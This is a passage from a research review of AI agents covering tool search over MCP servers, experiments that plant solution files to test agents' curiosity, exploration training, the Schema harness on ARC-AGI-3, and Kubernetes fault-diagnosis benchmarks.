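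A hit means only that at least one relevant tool was among the three. The example above would count as a hit, even though the agent couldn't have finished the repair. Recall, the share of all relevant tools that the search found, was 59.6 percent at K = 3. At K = 10, recall rose to 90.6 percent, but only about a quarter of the tools shown were relevant. The search did worst on the file tools, finding 49.3 percent of the relevant ones at K = 3, probably because the descriptions for reading, writing and copying a file are so similar.

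Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Mudunuri and colleagues report the same 99.6 percent token saving whether the search showed one tool or ten. But ten tools are about 8 percent of the full list of 121, so showing ten should save closer to 92 percent, unless those ten had unusually short descriptions. And when the search shows only one tool, the hit rate and the share of shown tools that are relevant must be equal, yet they report 85.0 percent for one and 92.1 percent for the other. It's safe to conclude that tool search saves most of the tokens and usually finds something useful, but the exact percentages are less certain.

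### Letting the agent ask in its own words

MCP-Zero, built by Fei and colleagues, searches with the agent's words instead of the user's. The harness tells the model that it may request a tool whenever it lacks one. The model then writes a short request that names the kind of server it needs and the operation it needs to perform. In the shop, an agent that has read the cart's logs might request a server that manages the cache and a tool that sets the cache's password. If that request has the vector (0, 0, 1), the reset tool scores 0.96 and ranks first, and the three tools that the earlier search showed all score 0.

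MCP-Zero matches a request in two stages. It compares the first part with the descriptions of servers and keeps the closest ones. It then compares the second part with the tools on those servers and ranks each tool by this formula:

score = (server similarity × tool similarity) × the larger of the two

The last factor favours tools that match very well in one respect. Suppose one tool has a server similarity of 0.9 and a tool similarity of 0.6, and another has 0.75 for both. Multiplying only the two similarities would rank the second tool higher, by 0.56 to 0.54. With the extra factor, the first tool ranks higher, by 0.49 to 0.42. If the returned tools don't suit the task, the model can reword its request and try again. It can also request more tools later, as the task becomes clearer.

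Fei and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on API-Bank's full set of tools. (API-Bank doesn't group its tools by server, so this tested only the second stage.) The figures are the percentage of single requests for which each method chose the right tool:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees all 48 tools | 69.2 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Search with the user's words | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
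| Search with the model's words | 95.2 | 95.2 | 96.6 |

The search with the user's words doesn't involve the model, so it has the same score in each column. The gap of more than 23 points between the two kinds of search is good evidence that the wording matters. The case against showing the whole list is weaker, since only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse with it. When the list contained just the few tools from the relevant domain, asking could reduce accuracy. In longer conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly every time from the short list but only 91.4 percent of the time with MCP-Zero. The big advantage of asking was that it cut the average number of tokens for a single request from 6,308 to 111.

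An agent can only ask for the tools it thinks it needs. If it wrongly concludes that the cart is short of memory, it will ask for a tool that raises the memory limit, and MCP-Zero will find one.

Training can make agents better at finding and using tools. Du and colleagues trained a model to decide at each step whether to search for tools, use one or finish. Its success rate on the LiveMCPBench benchmark rose from 15.79 to 26.32 percent, or from 15 to 25 of the 95 tasks. The training tasks and LiveMCPBench both have 70 servers and 527 tools, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. The trained model also improved on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark whose servers it hadn't seen.

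### When the right tools are on the list

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do when they already have good tool descriptions. Experts wrote its 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. For each task, the agent sees between 6 and 37 tools, 15 on average. It needs about four of them, and the others are plausible distractions. The request never names a server or a tool, and almost every task requires tools from at least two servers.

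In one task, a user researching advertising asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman and for the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate". The agent needs three of its twelve tools, one to search for papers and two to search the company's notes in Notion, an office application. The distractions include tools for Slack, for looking up who owns a web address, and for reading a separate store of facts called a knowledge graph.

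Bandi and colleagues score an answer by breaking the correct one into separate claims. A language model judges whether the agent's answer contains each claim in full (1 point), in part (0.5) or not at all (0), and the agent passes the task if the average is at least 0.75. The advertising task has five claims, two about the paper and three about the campaigns, since three campaigns tie for first place. Scale AI, where most of the benchmark's developers work, shows how two models did. GPT-5 found everything, including the tie. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the knowledge graph, which held facts about a construction company, and told the user there was no campaign data. It scored (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4 and failed. An answer that misses only one of the five claims altogether scores 0.8 and passes, so a pass doesn't mean that everything in the answer is right.

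GLM 4.5 had a description of the Notion tools in its context and didn't use them. To see how common such mistakes are, Bandi and colleagues had a language model sort about 6,900 failures by 20 models into eleven types:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Used no tools | 10.5% |
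| Didn't recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a tool's output | 7.6% |
| Wrote a faulty tool call | 6.9% |
| Invented facts | 4.1% |
| Reasoned wrongly | 4.1% |
| Broke a condition in the request | 1.7% |

Only 36.7 percent of the failures involved calling tools (using none, choosing the wrong one, writing a faulty call or not recovering from an error). The rest were failures to understand the request or to use what the tools returned.

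Choosing the wrong tool matters even less for newer models. It accounted for 11.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 1.7 percent of Opus 4.7's. The share of failures caused by stopping too early fell from 36.3 to 3.8 percent, while the share caused by combining results wrongly rose from 8.7 to 25.0 percent. Total failures fell only slightly, as the pass rate rose from 76.8 to 79.1 percent. Opus 4.7 kept going for longer and made more of its mistakes at the end, after it had collected the evidence.

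Scores have risen since. On Scale AI's leaderboard in late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had 88.1 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.2 and Claude Opus 5 had 85.8, each with a margin of error of about two points. Claude Opus 4.5 led an earlier version of the leaderboard with 62.3 percent. Its score is now 69.8 because Scale AI changed the judge and the limit on tool calls in April and rescored every model. Under the same rules, Opus 5 scores 16 points higher than Opus 4.5.

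These results partly support the idea of lookup. The best agents can pick four tools out of fifteen by their descriptions and get the right answer in more than eight tasks out of ten. But every agent in MCP-Atlas gets the descriptions, so the benchmark can't show how much worse agents would do without them. The tasks are also mostly requests for facts, while an agent that has to repair a shop needs to judge what the facts mean for a system that is failing as the agent investigates.

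### What a random sample of the registry contains

Bandi and colleagues chose stable, well-documented servers and ran the correct solution to each task to check that it worked. Afsar instead drew 400 servers at random from the official registry. He tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying passwords, and requested a list of tools from those that started.

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
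|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Didn't start properly | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Software no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

Needing credentials isn't a defect, since a real user might have them. But even if all 53 servers that needed them had worked, the total share of working servers would have been only 62 percent. Afsar tested 24 popular and reference servers in the same way, and 16 of them (66.7 percent) worked.

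Afsar could test only servers that run on the user's own host and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. These make up 30.7 percent of the registry, and their share is falling. Some of the servers that failed might have started on a second attempt. His test also opened with a handshake that the July version of MCP had just removed, so a server that accepts only the new version would have failed, though few are likely to have switched within weeks. Servers on the internet may be no more dependable. Afsar cites a security audit in which 41.6 percent of the servers that had responded were gone within three days.

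The servers that did start offered 2,766 tools. All but seven of the tools had a written description, and none had a serious error in its schema. However, 58.8 percent had none of the optional safety labels. An agent that finds a tool for restarting a cache may therefore be unable to tell from the tool's entry that a restart can erase customers' carts.

Afsar also compared these real tools with those in two benchmarks, BFCL and UltraTool. In BFCL, 68.8 percent of the entries had exactly the same name and description as another entry, and in UltraTool 85.6 percent did, against 0.4 percent of the real tools. This is partly by design, because a benchmark can use the same tool in many tasks. After removing the exact copies, he found that 2.8 percent of the real tools, 16.7 percent of those in BFCL and 0.3 percent of those in UltraTool had descriptions that shared most of their wording with another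 tool's, so on this measure the two benchmarks differ from the real tools in opposite directions.

Where the near-copies occur matters more for tool search. In BFCL, nearly all of them belonged to different tasks. Among the real tools, every near-copy was on the same server as the tool it matched, typically in a family of tools that list, fetch and create the same kind of thing. This pattern fits the weak results Mudunuri and colleagues got for file tools, and it suggests that search will usually find the right server but have trouble choosing among its tools. However, Afsar compared only words, so if two developers described the same function differently, their tools would not count as near-copies, even though an agent might still have to choose between them.

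### What a company could do with its own services

A company that runs its own MCP servers doesn't depend on the public registry. It can keep the servers running, give the agent the credentials it needs and label the tools that can destroy data. Afsar's results show what can happen to descriptions that nobody has to maintain, but a company can assign someone to maintain them. That person will have to update them regularly, because a list of dependencies is wrong as soon as a programmer adds a new one. Afsar cites a study of 19,099 registry entries in which the descriptions of only 8.6 percent of servers changed over about three months. Some of the others may have needed no changes, but that's unlikely to be true of all of them.

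Descriptions should help most with facts that the company knows and that change slowly, such as which services the checkout service calls, which repair commands exist and which of them are dangerous. A description written beforehand could not have included a later fault, such as the wrong password somebody set on the cache. A developer could add a tool that compares the running password with the stored one, but only after thinking of that fault. For faults nobody thought of, the agent still has to draw the right conclusion from logs and traces.

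## The case that agents act on habit and not on what they find

A good description of a system, a log line or an error message helps an agent only if the agent acts on what it reads. Some researchers think agents often fail to do this because they stick to their original plan out of habit.

The most direct evidence comes from Engländer and colleagues, who planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. They say the agents lacked what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to notice and investigate something unexpected but relevant.

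### Planting the answer

The researchers' method, solution injection, needs tasks with a known correct solution. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they saved the solution as solution.sh in the agent's working folder. AppWorld's tasks are everyday jobs, such as texting all the friends who don't have an account with a payment app, and the agent does them using a command that controls nine simulated apps. The researchers added a "solution" option to that command's help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

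Each agent tried every task ten times. An agent "saw" the solution if the file or help entry appeared in its context, and "used" the solution if any of its commands named it, so opening the file counted as use. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent saw and used the solution.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-bench Verified: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
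| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

These agents had room to improve. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks without a planted solution and 55.9 percent when one was planted. On AppWorld its score rose from 40.5 to 43.1 percent, but most of that gain must be chance, because the model called the solution command in only about one run in 200.

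### What made agents more likely to use it

Giving agents an extra tool made them less likely to use a planted solution. On SWE-bench Verified, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file editor. With gpt-oss-120b in Terminus, the editor raised the share of repairs that passed from 46.9 to 50.9 percent but cut use of the planted solution from 17.4 to 11.3 percent. In SWE-agent, use fell from 16.0 to 8.4 percent. The Terminus figures are the better guide because gpt-oss-120b in SWE-agent solved only 5.8 percent of the ordinary repairs without the editor, compared with 50.8 percent with it.

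Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around. They also write that the configurations with the most curiosity do best on the unmodified benchmarks. That is true of the prompts they tried, but the editor led to less curiosity and more repairs, an exchange most operators would accept.

More reasoning helped a lot on Terminal-Bench. Among the runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, the model used it in 17.7 percent at low reasoning effort, 36.7 percent at medium and 45.7 percent at high. On AppWorld, the share stayed near zero at every level.

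Instructions helped too. The table shows the effect of adding them to the prompt for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench:

| Added instruction | Used the planted solution | Solved the unmodified task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| Explore first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Explore first and be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Explore first and reflect on each result | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Explore first and investigate every file found | 37.1% | 44.5% |

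The main Terminal-Bench results use the setting in the last row. The prompt in that setting included an instruction to investigate every file the agent found, but the agent still left this file alone in more than half of the runs in which it had seen it.

To test the effect of training, Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A, a model from Cohere, where most of them work. They trained one version on a broad mix of command-line tasks and another on AppWorld's own training tasks. The AppWorld version solved more AppWorld tasks per attempt, 44.2 percent against 34.5 percent. But over ten attempts at each task, it used the planted solution at least once on only 26.9 percent of tasks, compared with 41.5 percent for the broadly trained version. The broadly trained version also solved slightly more tasks at least once in ten attempts, 69.0 percent against 65.8 percent, but this is weak evidence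 because the results of individual training runs overlap. The difference in use of the planted solution is clearer, since every broadly trained run used it on more tasks than any AppWorld run did.

They attribute the habit to training on successful examples in which each command returns roughly what the agent was looking for, so the agent is never rewarded for changing course. Their own examples may have added to this, because they kept only the shortest successful run for each task, which would remove most detours. They then tried three ways of training the habit away, including examples in which files vanished and came back halfway through a task. None increased use of the solution.

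### Inattention or restraint

Reluctance to cheat appears to explain little of the gap between finding a solution and using it, at least for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. The strongest evidence comes from changing the solution file's name. Engländer and colleagues put the solution in README.md, a file that agents open routinely and whose name doesn't suggest cheating. The model used it in 37.5 percent of runs, almost exactly as often as when the file was called solution.sh. Reluctance could still matter if the plainer name reduced use by about as much as removing the appearance of cheating increased it.

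They also used GLM-4.7 to classify what agents wrote in the three turns after each time they saw the solution, for runs in which the agent never used it. GLM-4.7 found no run in which the agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In most of the rest they didn't mention the solution, although gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench mentioned it and moved on in 44.6 percent. There was no category for "this would be cheating", but such runs would probably have been counted as a preference for the agent's own approach, and so make up 5 percent or less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the change of name, because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences its choices.

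Two further tests are harder to interpret. In one, the harness sent a message when the agent first saw the file, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and use of the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.1 to 53.3 percent. In the other, the prompt told the agent to run the file, and use rose to 95.0 percent. The second result shows that the agent could use the file, but the instruction also gave permission, so agents might previously have either not considered the file or thought they were not allowed to run it. The first test gave no explicit permission, so it is better evidence that agents had not considered the file.

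The AppWorld result is the most open to doubt. The help page described what the option did, and Engländer and colleagues didn't test a version with a harmless-sounding name. But in 99.6 percent of the runs in which GLM-4.7 saw the option and didn't call it, the model never mentioned it, which looks like inattention. In one run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone app.

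A bigger limitation is that none of the tested models was close to the strongest of 2026. The results also don't show a steady improvement with ability. GLM-4.7 used the solution more often than its predecessor GLM-4.5 on Terminal-Bench (49.9 percent of runs against 35.2) but less often on AppWorld (0.3 percent against 2.5). It also solved 63.3 percent of the unmodified AppWorld tasks, the most of any tested model. An agent that usually succeeds with its usual approach may have little reason to investigate an odd menu option, but GLM-4.7 still failed more than a third of the tasks when the answer was visible.

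The experiment's results would be harder to interpret with today's best models. Developers train models not to cheat, so a model might leave the file alone for that reason. The results would be easier to interpret if the experiment used a useful but legitimate clue, such as an engineer's note that someone had changed the cache's password.

### Rewarding agents for exploring

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) also blame training that rewards only finished tasks, and they tried to fix this by rewarding exploration as well. To measure exploration, they listed the facts a competent explorer should find in each simulated environment, such as which rooms exist and which objects the agent can use. An agent's coverage is the share of these facts, called checkpoints, that it finds.

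Agents had up to 100 steps and no assigned task in three text-based worlds, which involve household chores, school science and crafting objects from raw materials. Two small models explored poorly to begin with, and ordinary training on tasks made them worse. Average coverage fell from 22.2 to 12.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5 to 18.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. GPT-4.1 reached 49.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5 percent.

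The training method lets the model explore the same environment several times and compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets this score:

score = (its coverage − average coverage of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts cover 20, 40, 40 and 60 percent of the checkpoints. The average is 40 and the standard deviation is about 14, so the scores are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the choices in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely. Ye and colleagues mixed this exploration training with ordinary task training, using five task attempts for each exploration attempt.

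They tested the trained models in two ways. In one, the agent went straight to the task. In the other, it first explored without a task and wrote a summary of what it had learned, which the harness added to the prompt. These are the average success rates for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
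| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring before starting the task helped only the models that had learned to explore. Poor exploration left the agent with incomplete or misleading notes, and even the better explorer's notes hurt performance when it had only ten steps to gather them. Compared with task training alone, the mixed training brought modest gains of 3.3 points without a separate exploration phase and 6.0 points with one.

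The change in behaviour was larger. In failed runs, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4 percent to 24.9 percent, and the rate at which agents recovered from errors rose from zero to 20.1 percent. This is roughly what critics of current agents want, since an agent that repeats an invalid action is not responding to the error message.

These models are tiny by current standards, though. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage suggests that strong models may already explore well when told to. Ye and colleagues gave Claude's notes to Qwen3-4B and raised its success rate by 8.6 points on average, while Qwen's own notes lowered it by 2.2 points. But coverage measures only what an agent finds. The agents that ignored planted solutions had usually found them, so a high coverage score doesn't show that an agent will change its plan in response to what it finds.

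### Writing the rules down as a program

*Schema* describes a harness of the same name that makes it harder for an agent to overlook something unexpected. The model receives no extra training. As it learns how an environment works, it writes its theory as a program that predicts what the agent will observe next, given the current situation and an action.

1. The model writes or revises the program.

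2. The harness replays every action taken so far through the program and lists each prediction that differs from what really happened.

3. The model sets a goal, and a search procedure tries out sequences of actions inside the program. This costs no moves in the real environment.

4. The harness carries out the chosen plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the model.

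In one puzzle, the agent's program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue, so the program matched only 138 of the 139 recorded moves. The agent added a rule for the object that changes colours, and a replay confirmed that the new version matched all 139. A search through 795 distinct situations then found a way to finish the level in 15 steps.

The puzzle comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on a coloured grid. The player gets a handful of possible actions but no explanation of the rules or goal. The score for each level is the ratio of the number of actions a typical first-time human player needed to the number the agent took, squared and capped at 1.15. Later levels carry more weight. If a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and an agent matches the human on the first two but needs twice as many actions on the third, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)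 ÷ 6, or 62.5 percent.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 percent in Claude Code and 99.2 percent in Schema. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 percent in Codex and 96.7 percent in Schema, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4 percent in Claude Code and 86.1 percent in Schema. The models could already keep notes and run code in the ordinary harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, so the gains come from how Schema organises the work.

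To find out which parts mattered, *Schema* removed them one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete harness | 72.9% |
| No replay against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| Theory in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check after each action | 52.4% |

Removing the check after each action did the most damage. Without it, 58 percent of all actions came after a prediction had already failed within the same plan. In one level, the agent assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. It took 42 more actions after the first sign that this was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. The harness ran the whole plan before consulting the model again, so this failure differs somewhat from ignoring a planted solution. The practical result is similar, though,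 and an agent that sends a long batch of commands to a server takes the same risk.

In the table of prompts, the instruction to reflect on each result also asked the agent to compare the output with what it had expected, but this added little to a plain instruction to explore. In Schema, the model doesn't decide whether to make the comparison. If that is why Schema works, operators may be able to correct an agent's habits through the harness before anyone discovers the right training.

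The approach also worked with GPT-6 Astra in two other game environments. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, whose rules are also hidden, Schema won 19 at medium reasoning effort, while a basic harness won 11. At maximum effort, Schema won all 21 and the basic harness won 19. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, the agent learned early on that a player on ice slides until something stops it. Because the rule was in a program, the agent could still use it about 25,000 actions later, after the harness had shortened the conversation at least 20 times. The agent used it to plan a 38-move route across a new ice maze, and every prediction was right.

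### Scores on games with unstated rules

The best models now do very well on ARC-AGI-3, after failing almost completely in spring 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, bases the official results on games it doesn't release for general use. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also reports scores for a second harness, the provider adapter, which uses the model maker's features to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long conversations.

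| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

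The gap between the two harnesses suggests that many failures on such tests come from forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next and shortened long conversations. An agent that had lost its earlier reasoning would look like one that ignored what it saw. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such general settings fair, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

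Strong models also do some of what Schema requires when the harness does not require it. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and in the standard harness it kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote route-finding programs for a maze game with moving guards and a program that checked its predictions against what it observed. The benefit of Schema may therefore shrink as models improve, although Schema still helped GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench at lower reasoning effort.

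Smaller systems have also improved a lot. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that tests its guesses with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can still use when the conversation grows too long. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access.

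### From games to infrastructure

Learning is easier in these games than on a company's servers. ARC Prize notes that its environments are tightly bounded and deterministic, with fixed goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and nothing happens between the player's turns. In an online shop, customers keep buying and colleagues change settings while the agent investigates, and a restart that works at midnight may fail under afternoon traffic. Telemetry also shows only part of what is happening, sometimes late.

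This would be a problem for Schema's replay, which requires the program to reproduce every recorded observation. No program will predict the exact number of failed purchases in the next minute. An agent could still make rougher predictions. For example, before it raises the cart's memory limit, it could write down that the pod should stay up for ten minutes after the change. If the pod restarts after two minutes, the harness could cancel the remaining steps and make the agent reconsider.

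Experiments are also more dangerous on a live system than in a game. A player who loses a life can usually try again, but an agent that restarts the cache to see what happens may erase customers' carts. The agent would have to explore mostly with read-only commands. Agents in SREGym already ran many such commands before their first repair, so a general instruction to look around more would probably not have fixed their mistakes.

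The most important difference for the argument about habit is that a player without instructions has no familiar routine to fall back on and has to discover the rules. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore show that the best models can learn from what they observe when they have no alternative. They are much weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when it thinks it recognises the problem, as the agents that blamed low memory for the shop's password fault probably did.

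## Whether agents can find the cause of a fault

An agent that blames the wrong cause may have lacked the evidence or misread it. Diagnosis tests help separate these two problems because the agent only has to name the cause, not repair anything.

### How a diagnosis test is built

Researchers usually cause the failures they test agents on, because the cause of a real failure may be uncertain. They install a demonstration system, send it artificial traffic, break one thing and check that the symptoms appear. They then describe only the symptoms to the agent and compare its answer with their record of what they broke.

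The agent can investigate either a live system or a recording of it. In a live system, such as the one in SREGym, the agent can try anything an engineer could, but the same fault may be mild in one run and severe in the next. With a recording, every agent gets the same evidence but can answer only the questions that the researchers anticipated.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two demonstration systems, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. They planned 800 faults but dropped 46 that didn't produce stable symptoms. Kubernetes can hide a fault by working around it. For example, if one host refuses new pods, Kubernetes may start them on another.

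Each case includes the stored output of twelve diagnostic tools, which were run in advance with every argument that made sense. Cases on the ticket site have an average of 1,708 stored responses. When the agent asks for a service's logs, it gets the stored response.

The agent also receives lists of the possible components and fault types, and its answer is correct only if it picks the right one from each. These lists make the task easier than diagnosing a real incident, where engineers don't get a list that includes the answer.

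### One case and its evidence

An agent can pick the right answer by guessing, so Wang, Yu and colleagues also wrote an evidence graph for each case. It lists the facts an investigation should establish and the different ways to establish them.

In one case, requests to the shop's currency service fail. A Kubernetes service finds its pods by their labels, and this one requires a label that its pods don't have. The graph contains four facts:

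- M1: The service has no available pods.
- M2: The service accepts only pods with the labels "app=currencyservice" and "env=production".
- M3: The pods don't have the label "env=production".
- M4: A configuration file shows both the labels the service requires and the labels the pods get.

The agent's evidence is complete if it includes M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. The agent can use any command that reveals a fact, and extra commands don't lower this score.

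Incomplete investigations get partial credit. If the agent needs several facts together, the score is their average, and if it can choose between routes, the score is that of the better route. For example, if an agent establishes only M1 and M2, the route through M4 scores 0 and the route through M2 and M3 scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Averaging M1 with the better route gives a total of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

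In a similar case, a real agent correctly reported a label mismatch without looking at the pods. It saw that the shipping service had no pods and that the service selected pods by the label "shipping_service", so it guessed that the pods had a different label. The pods' label was "shippingservice". The guess was sensible, but an agent that had to fix the problem would still need to find out what the label should be.

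### Right answers without the evidence

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested eleven models in a simple harness with a limit of 20 steps. On average, the models got 59 percent of the shop cases and 49 percent of the ticket-site cases right. The best results were 78 percent on the shop, by GLM-5.1, and 68 percent on the ticket site, by GPT-5. None of the eleven is among the strongest models now available.

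GPT-5 also got 68 percent of the shop cases right, but it completed the evidence in only 39 percent. The table divides the shop cases by whether the diagnosis was right and whether the evidence was complete:

| Model | Right, complete | Right, incomplete | Wrong, complete | Wrong, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 33% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56% | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33% | 9% | 22% | 36% |

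Almost half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked part of the evidence. The graphs might have left out legitimate ways to reach the answer, so the researchers checked 100 such diagnoses from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log line or event without tracing it to the faulty setting or resource. In 22, it had guessed between explanations that it lacked the evidence to tell apart. Only five had used a valid route that the graph didn't include.

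GPT-5 had gathered complete evidence in only about one in eight of its wrong diagnoses, compared with more than one in three for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. This suggests that GPT-5 failed mostly because it had gathered too little evidence. But it used fewer than six of its 20 steps on average, so it could usually have kept investigating but settled on an answer instead.

Agents also identified the location of a fault more reliably than its type. On the shop, GPT-5 named the right component in 86 percent of cases and the right type of fault in 69 percent. The opposite mistake could happen on the ticket site, where several services share a database. When the database fails, the errors appear in the services' logs, so an agent may recognise a database error but attribute it to the service that logged it.

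Slowdowns on the ticket site were the hardest faults to solve. GPT-5 solved 88 percent of the site's faults that the researchers classed as easy, 89 percent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard ones were all performance faults, such as a network delay, and the best model solved 29 percent of them. In these cases every pod can look healthy while the slowdown spreads from service to service, and the logs don't show the cause. The recordings also replace the original metrics with a list of alerts, which may make such faults harder to find.

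### What a score on ITBench-AA means

*ITBench-AA* (2026), which Artificial Analysis developed with IBM, tests only diagnosis. Its incidents are like those in ITBench, of which Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that agents resolved 11.4 percent. The new benchmark has 59 tasks, 19 of which are not public. In each task, the agent searches a recording of a Kubernetes incident from a command line, for up to 100 turns, and submits a list of the components it believes caused the incident. Each model attempts every task three times.

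In one task, customers can't reach the shop's frontend. The agent reads the alerts to see when the trouble began, then uses traces and logs to narrow the problem to traffic into the frontend. It finds a network policy that blocks all of the frontend's ports. To be correct, the agent has to name this policy as the cause rather than the frontend.

An attempt scores zero if it misses any true cause, even if it finds others. Otherwise, its score is the share of the listed components that are true causes. For example, if an incident has one cause and the agent lists it along with one other component, the attempt scores 50 percent.

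When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 percent, Step 5 Preview second with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 52.5. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, wasn't in the top three but took the fewest turns of any model, 12.9 per task.

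A model that scores near 50 percent may have found most of the causes but listed too much else. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) explains that agents lost points for naming other symptoms, or the program that the researchers had used to inject the fault, which was in a sense the cause. Agents seemed to do this more in longer investigations. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

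Agents score much higher under more lenient rules. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 90 cases from eight public collections for *Free to Look, Free to Reason*; five of the cases came from ITBench. GPT-6.1 Sol, running in the Codex harness, gave a correct first answer in 87.0 percent of cases. The researchers told the agent when the incident had happened, counted only its first answer in this score, and excluded cases in which they could find no trace of the fault in the telemetry.

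### When the harness decides where to look

Bi and colleagues also ran five agents that other researchers had designed specifically for diagnosis. These agents' programs fix part of the investigation in advance, for example by requiring a set procedure or a vote among several copies of the model. The agents' average scores across three cheaper models ranged from 16 to 53 percent of cases correct. Three simple harnesses that left the reasoning to the model scored between 65 and 77 percent.

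One case shows how a fixed procedure can miss the evidence. A shop's inventory service couldn't find its pods, much like the currency service above, so it refused every request from the cart. The inventory service reported no errors, but it went from about 1,450 requests a minute to none while the cart's errors rose.

One specialised agent blamed the cart after following a procedure that didn't include reading logs. Another followed the chain of calls from the customer inwards and also blamed the cart, because it saw that the cart was the only service still receiving calls at that point. Two older statistical methods looked for metrics that had risen, so they ranked the inventory's request count second to last out of 373 metrics.

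Codex, running the same small model as the two specialised agents, wrote a program to compare every component before and during the fault. The output included a log line from the cart showing that the inventory had refused its connection. Codex named the inventory as the cause after seven commands. A company that makes its agent follow its engineers' checklist may therefore make the agent worse at diagnosing faults that the checklist doesn't cover.

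### Networks of routers and hosts

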